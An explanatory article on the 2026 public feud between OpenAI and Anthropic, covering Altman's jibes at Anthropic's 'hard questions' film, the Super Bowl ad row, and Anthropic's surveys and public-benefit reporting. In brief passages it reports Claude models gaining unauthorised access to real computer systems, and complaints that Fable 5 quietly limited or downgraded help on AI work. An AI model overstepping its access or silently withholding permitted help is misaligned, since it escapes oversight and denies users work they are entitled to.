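# Sam Altman's July 2026 criticism of Anthropic's "hard questions" film and of Claude

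## Anthropic, OpenAI and their quarrel before July 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that build large AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Sam Altman is its chief executive. Anthropic makes a competing chatbot, Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI with several colleagues to start the company. On 9 July 2026 Anthropic released a two-minute advertisement for Claude, "There's hope in hard questions", and Altman wrote that he had taken it for satire. He also reportedly complained that Claude had become less reliable and that Anthropic was restricting its users' access. The companies had been at odds since Anthropic's founding, and had already argued publicly over its advertising in February 2026.

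Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and, according to the news site The Decoder, a key figure behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. He left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president, and others. Anthropic attributes the split to disagreements about safety. According to a Wall Street Journal account in To Vima, there were also older and pettier reasons, involving power and credit. Amodei had tried to keep Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, away from the language models, and had resented being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama.

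Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. Its directors have to weigh that purpose against shareholders' returns, but it can raise capital and sell shares like any other company. OpenAI's operating company, which a nonprofit foundation controls, took the same legal form in October 2025, so neither company can cite the form as a difference between them.

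According to a Reuters feature that Daily Sabah carried in June 2026, Anthropic trained a first version of Claude in early 2022 and held it back to do safety research. That November, Altman heard rumours of a chatbot from Anthropic and told his staff to ship one as fast as they could. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in late 2023, directors briefly asked Amodei about merging the two companies under his leadership. Altman returned within days, but news of that conversation infuriated many OpenAI employees.

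### What each company was selling, and the race to list

In the week of 9 July 2026, Anthropic's most capable models were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both launched the month before (their suspension is covered below, under the charge about access). OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol broadly available that same week. Both companies sold chatbot subscriptions and charged developers for access to their models through an API, which lets one program call another. Each also sold a coding tool, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in which a model writes and corrects software for the user.

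Anthropic and OpenAI relied on different customers. Anthropic's revenue was running at $9 billion a year in early 2026, and more than 80% of it came from contracts with businesses, according to Inc.'s *Anthropic Takes a Shot at OpenAI With Its First-Ever Super Bowl Ads*. OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025, according to DeepLearning.AI's *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, and much of it came from consumers paying for ChatGPT. But the companies were increasingly competing for the same customers. A strong update to Claude Code in late 2025 put Anthropic ahead among programmers, and OpenAI responded by moving people and money into Codex and business software.

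Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the first formal step towards a stock exchange listing. OpenAI, which many advisers had expected to go first, followed a week later. Anthropic's latest funding round, of $65 billion, had valued it at just under $1 trillion, as The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC* reported, and OpenAI was aiming for about $1 trillion. *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (Goldman, 2026) had put their February valuations at roughly $500 billion for OpenAI and a reported $350 billion for Anthropic, so Anthropic's valuation had nearly tripled in under four months.

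The two companies also disagreed about how to count revenue. Anthropic counts everything a customer pays, including the part it passes on to partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI counts only what is left after it has paid Microsoft. In April OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that the company considered Anthropic's figures inflated. Anthropic told Reuters that it follows established accounting practice, because it is the principal in the sale and the cloud companies are only distributors. Whichever company is right, the difference in method makes Anthropic's headline revenue look higher relative to OpenAI's. Gil Luria, an analyst at D. A. Davidson, saw this difference as a reason for Anthropic to go public first, because the first company to list would set the pattern for how such companies report.

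There were rumours of a lawsuit, but International Business Times' *OpenAI vs. Claude* (2026), published four days after the July film, pointed out that neither company was suing the other.

### The Super Bowl films

The February row began with OpenAI's announcement on 16 January 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), that it would soon start testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Only logged-in American adults on the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan would see them, and more expensive subscriptions would have none. The advertisements would appear below answers, labelled and separate from them, and would not influence them. OpenAI promised not to sell conversations to advertisers and to keep advertisements away from health, mental health and politics. It would, however, choose each advertisement to suit the current conversation. One mock-up showed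 a sponsored hot sauce below dinner-party recipes.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) linked the decision to test ads to OpenAI's search for new revenue before a possible stock market listing. At Davos a few days later, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, defended the ads by appealing to the company's mission, which she said was not "for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'*, 2026).

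Anthropic answered on 4 February with four short comic films titled "A Time and a Place". The Super Bowl, the American football final and the most expensive advertising slot in the country, was four days away. The London agency Mother made the films and Jeff Low directed them (Famous Campaigns, *Claude campaign imagines a dystopian ad-filled future*, 2026). In each, a person asks for help from a chatbot, played by an actor who imitates its eager manner. The advice starts well and then turns into a sales pitch.

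Each film opens with a single word on screen, and the blog Global Nerdy matches the words to the scenes. In "Betrayal", a man wants to communicate better with his mother, and a therapist-like figure recommends a dating site that pairs young men with older women. In "Violation", a man at the gym wants a six-pack quickly. He gives his height and gets an ad for insoles that will make him taller. "Deception" is about a business idea, and "Treachery" is about a student's essay. Muse by Clios' *You Won't Find Ads In Claude AI, Says Anthropic's Big Game Ad* reports that the film about the mother ran for 60 seconds before the game and the gym film ran for 30 seconds during it.

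The version of the films that Altman saw closed with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Anthropic had softened this line by game day. The Verge's *Anthropic's Super Bowl ad has a change* (2026) noted that the broadcast ended instead by saying that ads have their time and place and that "Your conversations with AI should not be one of them".

None of the films names ChatGPT or OpenAI, and Daniela Amodei insisted on *Good Morning America* that the advertisement was not about any company but Anthropic. That is hard to believe, because the campaign's entry for a D&AD design prize, *A Time and a Place*, traces the campaign to competitors' announcements that they would introduce advertisements, and describes the films as showing "just how unfunny our competitor's motives really are". In May 2025 Anthropic had already put up billboards around San Francisco reading "The one without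 all the drama", which many people took as a reference to Altman's firing and return.

*Claude is a space to think*, the written pledge Anthropic published alongside the films, is more careful than they are. Anthropic promised that Claude's users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations and no paid placements in Claude's answers. It argued that a user who mentions sleeping badly should get the most useful answer, but a company that earns money from advertising has a reason to look for a sale in the same conversation. Anthropic conceded that some forms of advertising would be less harmful than others, and that other companies might reasonably decide differently. It also said that if it needed to revisit the approach, it would be open about its reasons.

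### Altman's reply, and how much of it was accurate

Altman replied the same day with a post of about 420 words on X, which Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026) reprints in full. He began by granting that the films were funny and that he had laughed, but the rest of the post was an attack.

Altman first accused Anthropic of dishonesty. He wrote that OpenAI's main principle for advertisements ruled out exactly what the films showed, and that Anthropic was using "a deceptive ad to critique theoretical deceptive ads that aren't real". He was right about the placement of advertisements. The films put the pitch inside the answer, in the adviser's own voice, which OpenAI had said three weeks earlier it would not do. TechRadar's *'I wonder why Anthropic would go for something so clearly dishonest'* observed that Altman cared enormously about the difference between advertisements below answers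 and advertisements inside them, which hardly matters to a 30-second commercial.

The films were closer to the truth about targeting. OpenAI did intend to choose advertisements based on what a person had just typed, so a man asking about his abdominal muscles could well have seen insoles advertised under the reply. A satire about the near future can also be a fair forecast even when it misdescribes a current plan. The Decoder defended the films on that ground, citing Altman's 2023 warning that AI would become superhumanly persuasive long before it became generally intelligent. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* was skeptical of both companies. It pointed out that Altman had already changed his mind about advertisements once, and said Anthropic's decision to go without them was probably temporary too. The films would have misled a viewer who knew nothing else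 about OpenAI's announcement, but that does not make the concern they raised about where advertising leads dishonest.

Altman then wrote that "Anthropic serves an expensive product to rich people," adding that OpenAI did this too but also wanted to reach billions who cannot pay. His claim was wrong about price. Claude had a free version, and TechCrunch's *Sam Altman got exceptionally testy over Claude Super Bowl ads* listed monthly prices of $0, $17, $100 and $200 for Claude and $0, $8, $20 and $200 for ChatGPT. Claude had no equivalent to the $8 plan, but that was one of two ChatGPT plans that would carry advertisements.

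The claim was partly true of Claude's users. The research group Epoch AI pooled three surveys of American adults from March and April 2026 and found that about 80% of Claude's weekly users lived in households earning $100,000 or more, compared with 60% for ChatGPT and 50% for all adults. The Claude figure is based on only 201 people, but even the low end of its margin of error, 75%, is well above ChatGPT's figure. However, $100,000 is a low threshold for calling a household rich, since half of all adults live in households that meet it.

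Altman also claimed that ChatGPT had more free users in Texas than Claude had total users in the United States. The first of those surveys, published by Ipsos (2026), found that in early March 31% of American adults had used ChatGPT in the past week and 3% had used Claude. Texas has about 9% of the country's adults. If Texans use ChatGPT at the same rate as other Americans, its weekly users there, including paying users, equal about 2.8% of all American adults. By this rough estimate the claim was narrowly false in early March, but Claude was growing, so it may have been true when Altman made it a month earlier. Epoch AI measured Claude's share at 4.4% by the middle of March and found no other service in the survey with a statistically significant rise.

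Altman's last charges were about control. He wrote that Anthropic blocks "companies they don't like", including OpenAI, from its coding tool. He also said it wants to write the rules for what people may do with AI, and now wants to dictate other companies' business models. He then called it an "authoritarian company" on "a dark path".

*Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude's API on 1 August 2025, after learning that OpenAI engineers were using Claude Code ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic said OpenAI had breached its terms of service. OpenAI called its use "industry standard" and the decision disappointing, and The American Bazaar noted that Anthropic had offered to keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests. Altman is therefore right that Anthropic blocked OpenAI, the only blocked company he named, but he is guessing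 that dislike was the motive.

Anthropic and OpenAI both set rules for the use of their models. The complaint about business models is the weakest, because Anthropic had explicitly said in its pledge of the same day that other companies might reasonably choose differently.

### From the Super Bowl to Cannes

OpenAI ran its own Super Bowl advertisement, an earnest one about Codex and the people who build with it. During the game Daniel Steigman, who worked on Codex, wrote on X that he preferred OpenAI's "positive outlook on AI" to the negative outlook in Anthropic's films. Brockman reposted this and called it a fundamental difference between the companies. The same complaint, that Anthropic sells its product by making AI look frightening, came up again in July.

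Marketing people mostly thought Anthropic had won. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad got under Sam*, quotes Galloway, a marketing professor, who thought Altman had made a big mistake. Galloway argued that a market leader should never mention the competition and that an essay-length rebuttal only made Anthropic look like a serious threat. He also predicted that Anthropic would be worth more than OpenAI within a year. Others disagreed. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent millions on Super Bowl ads to roast OpenAI* called the campaign "advertising dressed up as principle" and argued that advertisements in a chatbot are a product design choice, with cheaper access as a benefit to weigh against the drawbacks.

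At a summit in India later that month, Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked the technology executives on stage to join hands. Altman and Amodei, who were standing next to each other, would not join theirs. In March, Amodei accused Altman of exploiting Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon to benefit OpenAI.

On 26 June two of the four films, the one about the mother and the one about the six-pack, won the Film Grand Prix at Cannes Lions, the advertising industry's main festival. Cannes Lions' *Final winners announced for Glass* (2026) confirms the prize and reports 1,469 entries in the category. shots' *Cannes Lions 2026* (2026) adds that a third film from the campaign won a gold. The jury president, Pelle Sjoenell, praised a challenger for turning the market leader's own announcement against it, "like corporate aikido". His comment fairly describes what Daniela Amodei had denied on television.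 Anthropic released its next film thirteen days after the win.

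## What the film shows and what Anthropic promised with it

Anthropic released "There's hope in hard questions" on 9 July 2026. Mother, the London agency behind the Super Bowl films, also made this one. *Mother's new Anthropic ad* (Hall, 2026) says the agency had just won at Cannes. Creative Salon's *Anthropic takes on AI's hardest questions* credits Myles McAuliffe with directing the film, Mother-Made with producing it and Initiative with the media work.

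At a closed meeting with investors and advisers earlier in 2026, a director suggested that Anthropic run an image campaign about the good AI could do in fields such as drug discovery, like those Microsoft and Facebook ran in their heyday. Dario Amodei immediately refused, reportedly answering that people used to do it that way, but this time the questions were closer to human survival. People in the room described the exchange to The Information, a technology news site, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026) carries the account in Chinese translation.

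### The film from start to finish

The film opens on a burning house. The rest is mostly still photographs, with people's voices over a sparse piano track. One voice asks "Can AI be trusted?" over what looks like surveillance footage in which software scans the faces of a crowd. Another asks "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?", and the film cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. Landymore (2026) remarked in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* that a viewer could take this opening for a public service announcement.

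The cemetery appears to be Arlington, the American military cemetery outside Washington, according to a Ukrainian account of the film, *Найновіша реклама Anthropic лякає людей* (Сизов, 2026). It also lists a homeless man asleep on a street and a group of miners, presumably digging up raw materials for smartphones. One viewer said the headstones were on screen for half a second, but they drew some of the angriest reactions (discussed below).

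The film becomes warmer about halfway through. shots' *Anthropic prompts hope for the future* describes the voices growing more hopeful as the film gathers pace. Creative Moment's *Anthropic asks the hard questions, but has it built your trust?* quotes the line "Could AI help people stop feeling misunderstood?" Another speaker says "We don't want to lose the most beautiful parts of life," which is at least as much a worry as a hope. The second half doesn't answer the first half's questions, and Creative Moment fairly called the whole film a collage of questions rather than answers.

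In the last shot, a person looks into the sea while the title appears on screen, according to DesignRush's *Anthropic Opens the Floor for the Public*. The campaign's sign-off, which also appears near the bottom of its website, is "Keep thinking". Anthropic uses that slogan across its advertising for Claude, and The Stable describes the film as an extension of the same brand campaign.

ContentGrip's *Anthropic’s new Claude film bets on “hard questions” as a brand stance* gives the film's length as two minutes, while STALKR's *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026), written by the picture researchers who worked on the film with Mother, gives it as 90 seconds. They probably describe different cuts.

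Anthropic wrote in *Inviting hard questions* (2026), the announcement released with the film, that viewers would hear hopes and worries "from people we've spoken with". It did not name these people or explain how it had chosen them. On the campaign's website, *There’s hope in hard questions*, Anthropic says it travelled across the United States to hear people's questions, and it presents some of them with portraits and audio. One contributor is Kamille, a substitute teacher and tattoo artist who waited six years for the diagnosis of a chronic illness. She asks whether AI will help make medical diagnosis quicker.

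There is no particular reason to doubt that the questions are genuine, but Anthropic and Mother chose them, put them in order and matched them with pictures. They paired the question about the brakes with a graveyard, which the person who asked it may not have had in mind.

The film first aired on television the weekend after its release, during the World Cup quarterfinal between Argentina and Switzerland. According to STALKR, it aired extensively during the tournament. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's New AI Ad Is So Disturbing* (2026) reports that it had 3.3 million views on X between 9 and 15 July. Some of those viewers probably came because of the argument over the film, since the period includes the two days after Altman's post about it. The figure also excludes the television audience, which may well have been larger.

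### The survey of 52,000 Americans

Creative Moment reports that the film followed conversations with more than 120,000 people worldwide. The figure seems to come from two surveys, one of 52,000 Americans and one of 81,000 Claude users. The survey of Americans was an online questionnaire rather than a series of conversations.

Anthropic calls that questionnaire the Anthropic Public Record. The polling company YouGov ran it between 1 November and 11 December 2025 and collected answers from 51,993 members of its online panel, all aged 16 or over. YouGov drew a separate sample for each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, usually aiming for about 1,000 people, with quotas for age, gender, education and race. The answers were then weighted to match the national population. Anthropic (2026) published the results on 12 June, four weeks before the film.

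Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's came first, with 48%, followed by helping people with disabilities, with 36%. Respondents also flagged which of 20 possible harms concerned them and rated how worried they were. Job loss came first, with 64%, followed by "cognitive dependency" (people losing the ability to think for themselves), with 56%, and misinformation, with 52%.

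Anthropic warns that the figures for hopes and fears are not comparable, and they don't show that Americans fear AI more than they hope for good from it. People could pick only three hopes but any number of fears, and the fear figures include everybody who was at least "somewhat worried". For 17 of the 20 harms, most people said they were not worried.

Most people who worry about depending on AI do not, for now, depend on it. When Anthropic asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable the next day, only about a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who did not worry.

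Some of the results were awkward for Anthropic. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The federal government scored 20% and independent experts 43%. Seventy-one percent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, as did 68% of Republicans. Asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% included legal liability for AI companies in their top three answers, and 44% included putting safety before growth. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these results. The low trust in AI companies may help explain why the film features members of the public rather than Anthropic's executives.

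In the survey, 27% of respondents put slowing AI development for the sake of safety among their top three answers, so there is some public support for the question about the brakes, but it is not the public's main concern. Respondents worried more about criminals, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". The face-scanning footage is therefore closer to Americans' worries than the cemetery is, if the cemetery stands for human extinction.

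The national margin of error is 0.6 percentage points, but that covers only chance variation in who was sampled. It doesn't account for people an online panel misses because they are not online. The margin for single states runs from 2.6 to 9.1 points, so the finding that worry about jobs was highest in Iowa (71%) and lowest in Mississippi (57%) deserves little weight. The answers date from late 2025, and Anthropic treats them as a baseline for later rounds.

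Anthropic also has a conflict of interest. It sells AI and lobbies for particular rules on AI, and it ended its account of the results by pointing readers to its own policy proposals, which include mandatory independent safety testing. This isn't evidence that it skewed the questions, but it does have reasons to care which options are listed, so it would be useful for another organisation to repeat the exercise.

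### The survey of 81,000 Claude users, and the focus groups

For the second survey, 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages took part in longer, open-ended interviews through Anthropic Interviewer, a tool in which Claude asks the questions. Open-ended interviews can turn up answers that nobody thought to put on a list, but some people may have been more polite, or more frank, about their fears of AI with an AI interviewer than they would have been with a person.

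Job loss and cognitive dependency were among the top fears here too. Educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average participant to say they had personally seen people's thinking skills deteriorate, presumably in their students. Many participants hoped for more time outside work. A worker in Colombia said AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks, and a lawyer in India who had been afraid of Shakespeare's prose began reading *Hamlet*. Anthropic chose these stories for the foreword to a company report, so they show what some users valued but not how common such experiences are.

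This survey's main weakness is that Claude users don't represent the general public. In the United States, they were a small and unusually well-off group. People who had tried AI and disliked it, or who wanted nothing to do with it, were unlikely to be asked. Surveying more users would not fix this, because the same people would still be missing.

In Anthropic's survey of the public, 54% of Americans who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who did not use AI at all. Cognitive dependency worried 46% of daily users at work and 62% of people who never used AI at work. Using AI may make people less worried, or less worried people may be quicker to use it. Either way, a survey of users will tend to understate how worried everyone else is. The ranking of the fears seems more reliable than the percentages, since job loss and dependency came near the top in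 both surveys.

Anthropic also held dozens of in-person focus groups, but its July announcement did not report their findings or say who took part. Separately, it met philosophers, clergy, lawyers, writers, psychologists and civic leaders. Those meetings dealt partly with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic described this work as in its early phases and said only that it "might inform" how the company develops Claude.

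### What Anthropic promised

The film advertises the Hard Questions initiative, whose website invites people to send in questions about AI and read other people's. Anthropic said it would "publicly track and report the specific actions we're taking to address those questions" and be open about how it "might fall short" of its own goals.

That is a more concrete offer than most advertisements make, but Anthropic set no deadline or measure of success and named nobody outside the company to check the results. DesignRush took the wording about shortfalls to mean that Anthropic would report where it falls short, but a company can explain how it *might* fall short without admitting that it has. Anthropic could also easily report progress on its own goals instead of answering the public's questions.

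### What Anthropic had reported by December 2026

The campaign's website had a link labelled "See our progress so far". The page that best fits the label is Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, which was online by October 2026. Anthropic plans to add to the page over time. The page links to a longer document, the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), and Anthropic intends to publish one every year. Anthropic was featuring the report on its home page in late November.

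The report is organised around five "pillars", each worded as a goal already reached:

1. The technical problems of AI safety are solved.
2. AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law.
3. AI strengthens democracy and global stability.
4. AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.
5. AI's benefits are shared by everyone.

Anthropic means these as definitions of success and does not claim to have achieved them. The first is certainly a long way off. The critique *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a section headed "The Technical Problems of AI Safety Are Not Solved." Mowshowitz, a blogger, credits the company with a relatively strong safety culture but thinks it is still inadequate.

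The report does give specific results, several of which bear on questions Anthropic raised in July. On disease, Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that Claude designed new protein binders, small proteins that latch onto a target, an early step in making many drugs. She also writes that the World Health Organization's Africa office now uses Claude to produce its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a day. On security, she reports that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. These are Anthropic's own figures for its product, and they support the claim that AI can do good more than the claim that Anthropic acted on what the public asked.

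Job loss was the most common fear in Anthropic's survey. On 18 October, in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic gave workers displaced by AI as an example of what the fund could address, and said it had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labour market. It gave few details about the fund at that point. Anthropic would own it outright and "might explore" large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people. On 28 October, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company expanded its science programme to 20 foundations, institutions and research groups.

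By early December, though, Anthropic does not appear to have published the account it offered in July, listing the public's questions and the actions it was taking on each. Nor does it seem to have disclosed how many questions people sent, which were most common, or whether any changed a decision. The pillars come from the company's charter, and Anthropic could have written much the same report without receiving any questions.

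Anthropic's record on admitting shortfalls is better than that might suggest, although some of the plainest admissions came outside the initiative. On 30 July, three weeks after the film, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It later described changes to its security and said it planned an independent review with METR, which tests AI models. In August, Amodei said the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*).

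Anthropic mostly assesses its own performance here. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that a public benefit corporation, unlike a nonprofit, has no duty to file public documents with the tax authorities every year. Anthropic's annual report is to that extent voluntary. It closes with a second opinion from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within Anthropic's own structure that the company set up to oversee how well it serves its mission. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) cites experts who think the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, an academic Ortutay interviewed, said the real test would come if the public benefit became costly.

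Anthropic already keeps at least one record of the kind it promised. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it started before the film, sets target dates for goals, and Anthropic later reports whether it met them. In February 2026 it committed to building an in-house system by 1 January 2027 for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders whom Anthropic rewards for finding them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the two on its safeguards against biological weapons and completed the goal on 6 October. Anthropic judged the comparison itself, but anyone can look up what it said it would do and by when. It could list the public's questions in the same way, with a date and a status for each.

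## What Altman said, and when

Altman posted his joke about the film on X on Monday 13 July 2026, four days after Anthropic released it. TechRadar's *I thought it was satire* quotes him as writing that he "thought this was satire". He added that he had looked for a misspelt account name such as "c1audeai". Claude's real account is "claudeai", and impersonators often substitute similar-looking characters, such as the digit 1 for the letter l, to defraud people or make fun of a company. Altman was joking that the film made Anthropic look so bad that he assumed somebody had faked it.

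Altman made no claim about Claude in the joke, and his only claim about the film was that people could mistake it for a parody. This left critics almost nothing to check, unlike his 420-word post in February. IBTimes UK put the joke in its headline and tagged the story "openai ceo trolls claude", which is a fair description. TechRadar noted that Altman was hardly a neutral observer.

### The interview on the day of the film

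Altman had talked about AI at greater length in an interview on 9 July, while he was at a conference in Sun Valley. The film came out that day, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the general public. Altman never mentions Anthropic, Claude or the film in the interview transcript (CNBC, 2026).

Much of what Altman said was a sales pitch. He called Sol the best model in the world for most people and said OpenAI wanted to be the "most dependable, most reliable" partner for businesses.

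Altman said Sol was "54 percent more token efficient" on agentic coding tasks, which are programming jobs that a model does largely by itself. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word. Developers usually pay by the token, so a model that uses fewer can be cheaper to run. Altman did not name the test or the rival model. CNBC described the rival as Anthropic's latest model in its title for the video clip.

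The 54% figure is also ambiguous. It could mean that Sol does 54% more work per token, and so needs about 35% fewer tokens for the same job, or that it needs 54% fewer tokens, and so does more than twice as much work per token. Either way, a customer would also need the price per token to work out the saving.

The interview also suggests why Altman might have disliked the film. He said there had been "too much talk about all the negativity" and that most of it had not come true as the industry had predicted. His main example was jobs. He had seen very little job loss so far, despite predictions that half of all jobs would disappear. He partly credited companies' work on safeguards and said there was more to do.

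Altman compared AI to air travel. Passengers want to assume a plane is safe without thinking about whether it will crash, and he hoped people could use AI the same way. The film does nearly the opposite, since it prompts viewers to think about whether AI can be trusted. The two companies could disagree about whether users should have to think about safety even if they agreed on every safety measure.

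The comparison has a weakness, though. Passengers can stop thinking about crashes because regulators and accident investigators have studied them for decades. Altman said in the same interview that OpenAI had just gone through its first government review of a new model. The review had delayed Sol by a couple of weeks, and OpenAI had made "many changes" to deal with problems that officials found. Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, noted that Altman did not say what they were. So OpenAI, too, had just held back a model and added safeguards to it, although Altman said he wanted broad access.

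### What else happened that week

The newsletter Every (2026) reported that Anthropic responded to the pressure of Sol's release by resetting all Claude users' five-hour and weekly usage allowances, and that some people saw this as an attempt to stop users from leaving for OpenAI. Thibault Sottiaux, who works on Codex and ChatGPT at OpenAI, reposted Anthropic's announcement with the words "I smell fear." His taunt was about the usage limits and is separate from Altman's joke about the film.

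On 12 July, the day before that joke, Anthropic extended subscribers' access to Fable 5 by another week. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly usage limit on it. Willison (2026) attributed the extension to competition from Sol. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI announced 6 million Codex users on 12 July and 7 million about a day later, up from 2 million in March.

Altman was therefore mocking a competitor when its customers had an unusually good reason to consider switching. The timing explains why the joke was worth making, but it doesn't make him wrong about the film.

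Altman also criticised OpenAI. In a post on X, he wrote that "We did not have our best last 12 months ever" and that this was mostly his fault. ThePrint's *Sam Altman takes responsibility for OpenAI struggles* (2026) covered the post in mid-July and mentioned users' complaints about bland answers and clunky updates to the desktop app. The admission was also partly promotional, since Altman went straight on to describe what OpenAI was about to do.

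### The complaints about reliability and access

Altman also reportedly said that Claude had become less reliable and that Anthropic was restricting its users' access. No post, transcript or recording appears to preserve either remark in his own words, so both are secondhand reports, and neither has a firm date. The CNBC transcript contains neither remark. Its closest line, about dependability, refers to OpenAI.

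Somebody may have recycled one of Altman's older complaints, but his February post attacking the Super Bowl films can't be the source of both July remarks. Dataconomy ran the February story under the headline *Altman accuses Anthropic of restricting access to Claude Code* (Çelebi, 2026), which is very close to the July charge. But Altman was then objecting that Anthropic shut rival companies out of its coding tool, and he did not say that Claude was unreliable.

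In April he made a different complaint about access. Anthropic had decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos, publicly because it was too good at finding security flaws in software. Index.vn reports that only 11 organisations got access, among them Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Altman told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that this was "clearly incredible marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him comparing Anthropic to a company that builds a bomb, says it is about to drop it on somebody, then offers to sell them a shelter for $100 million. He suggested that some people in technology use safety as a reason to keep AI in the hands of a small group.

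Altman conceded in the same interview that companies would have to release "very dangerous models" in different ways, but said OpenAI would lean towards larger releases. The April dispute was therefore about how far to restrict releases. He also suggested that Anthropic was partly to blame for an attack on his home, a far more serious accusation than anything in the July joke.

Other people had complained about Claude in June, when researchers and developers accused Anthropic of limiting what Fable 5 would do for them when they worked on AI itself. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) imagined the model apologising for "becoming a bit dumb" on the subject. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that a day later Anthropic said it would start telling users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns. If Altman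 had this episode in mind in July, his two complaints may have been one, because a user who gets a weaker answer without being told loses access to the better one and is also likely to conclude that the model has become unreliable.

The missing wording matters because both charges can mean several things. A company can restrict access by blocking a competitor, withholding a model from the public, capping how much subscribers use it or refusing certain requests. Anthropic had done each of these by July 2026, so a vague enough charge of restricting access is bound to be true. TechRadar also found quite a few people asking for more access to Fable in the comments under the film, so the demand didn't come only from rivals.

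"Less reliable" is no clearer. It could mean that the service was offline more often or that it gave worse answers. The comparison also needs a starting date, since a product can be worse than it was in the spring but better than it was a year earlier. Unlike the satire joke, both complaints are factual and can be tested once their meaning is settled. They were also useful to OpenAI, which was marketing a rival product as dependable that same week.

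### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic does not appear to have replied directly to any of Altman's July remarks. The closest to a reply was an August comment by Amodei, which Willison (2026) reproduced on the 16th. Amodei was responding to the wider criticism that AI leaders' warnings had turned the public against the technology.

He agreed that the public had a negative view of AI and that this was a serious problem. He thought the main cause was not warnings but ordinary people's decades-old distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry, which makes them suspect that AI is another scheme at their expense. He thought a "glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin" would not win them back. He believed that most people now see the promise that AI will cure cancer as deceptive, and that "actually curing cancer" would work better than promising it.

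Anthropic's survey gives this some support, since respondents trusted the federal government only slightly more than they trusted AI companies. But the survey doesn't rule out that the warnings did damage. People could distrust the whole industry and also be more frightened because its leaders keep telling them to be.

Amodei also told critics to concentrate on what AI companies had failed to deliver "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing". This is less persuasive because Anthropic had just bought television time during the World Cup for a film whose whole purpose was messaging, and a company that advertises has to expect people to judge its advertisements.

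### Democratic AI, and the calls to slow down

In late July Altman returned to an argument he calls "democratic AI". Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, traces its fullest version to Altman's 2024 Washington Post opinion article. Altman argues that either the United States and its allies will build AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments will use it to strengthen their power. Stan contrasts this with Amodei's call for tighter controls on chip exports.

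*Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast Alpha, 2026), published on 26 July, summarises an interview in which Altman also talked about "AI authoritarianism". In February he had called Anthropic an "authoritarian company", so he uses the word broadly, for anything from governments to a competitor's terms of service. He said in the same interview that Codex had overtaken Claude Code and that most of the best programmers he knew used Codex. This is another sales argument, and his acquaintances are not a representative sample of programmers.

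Altman and Amodei sounded much closer in September. On the 12th Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that the industry should deliberately slow how quickly AI becomes more capable. According to the Japanese company Timewell, Altman said within hours that OpenAI "will do the same" on embedded evaluators (outside testers who work inside an AI company).

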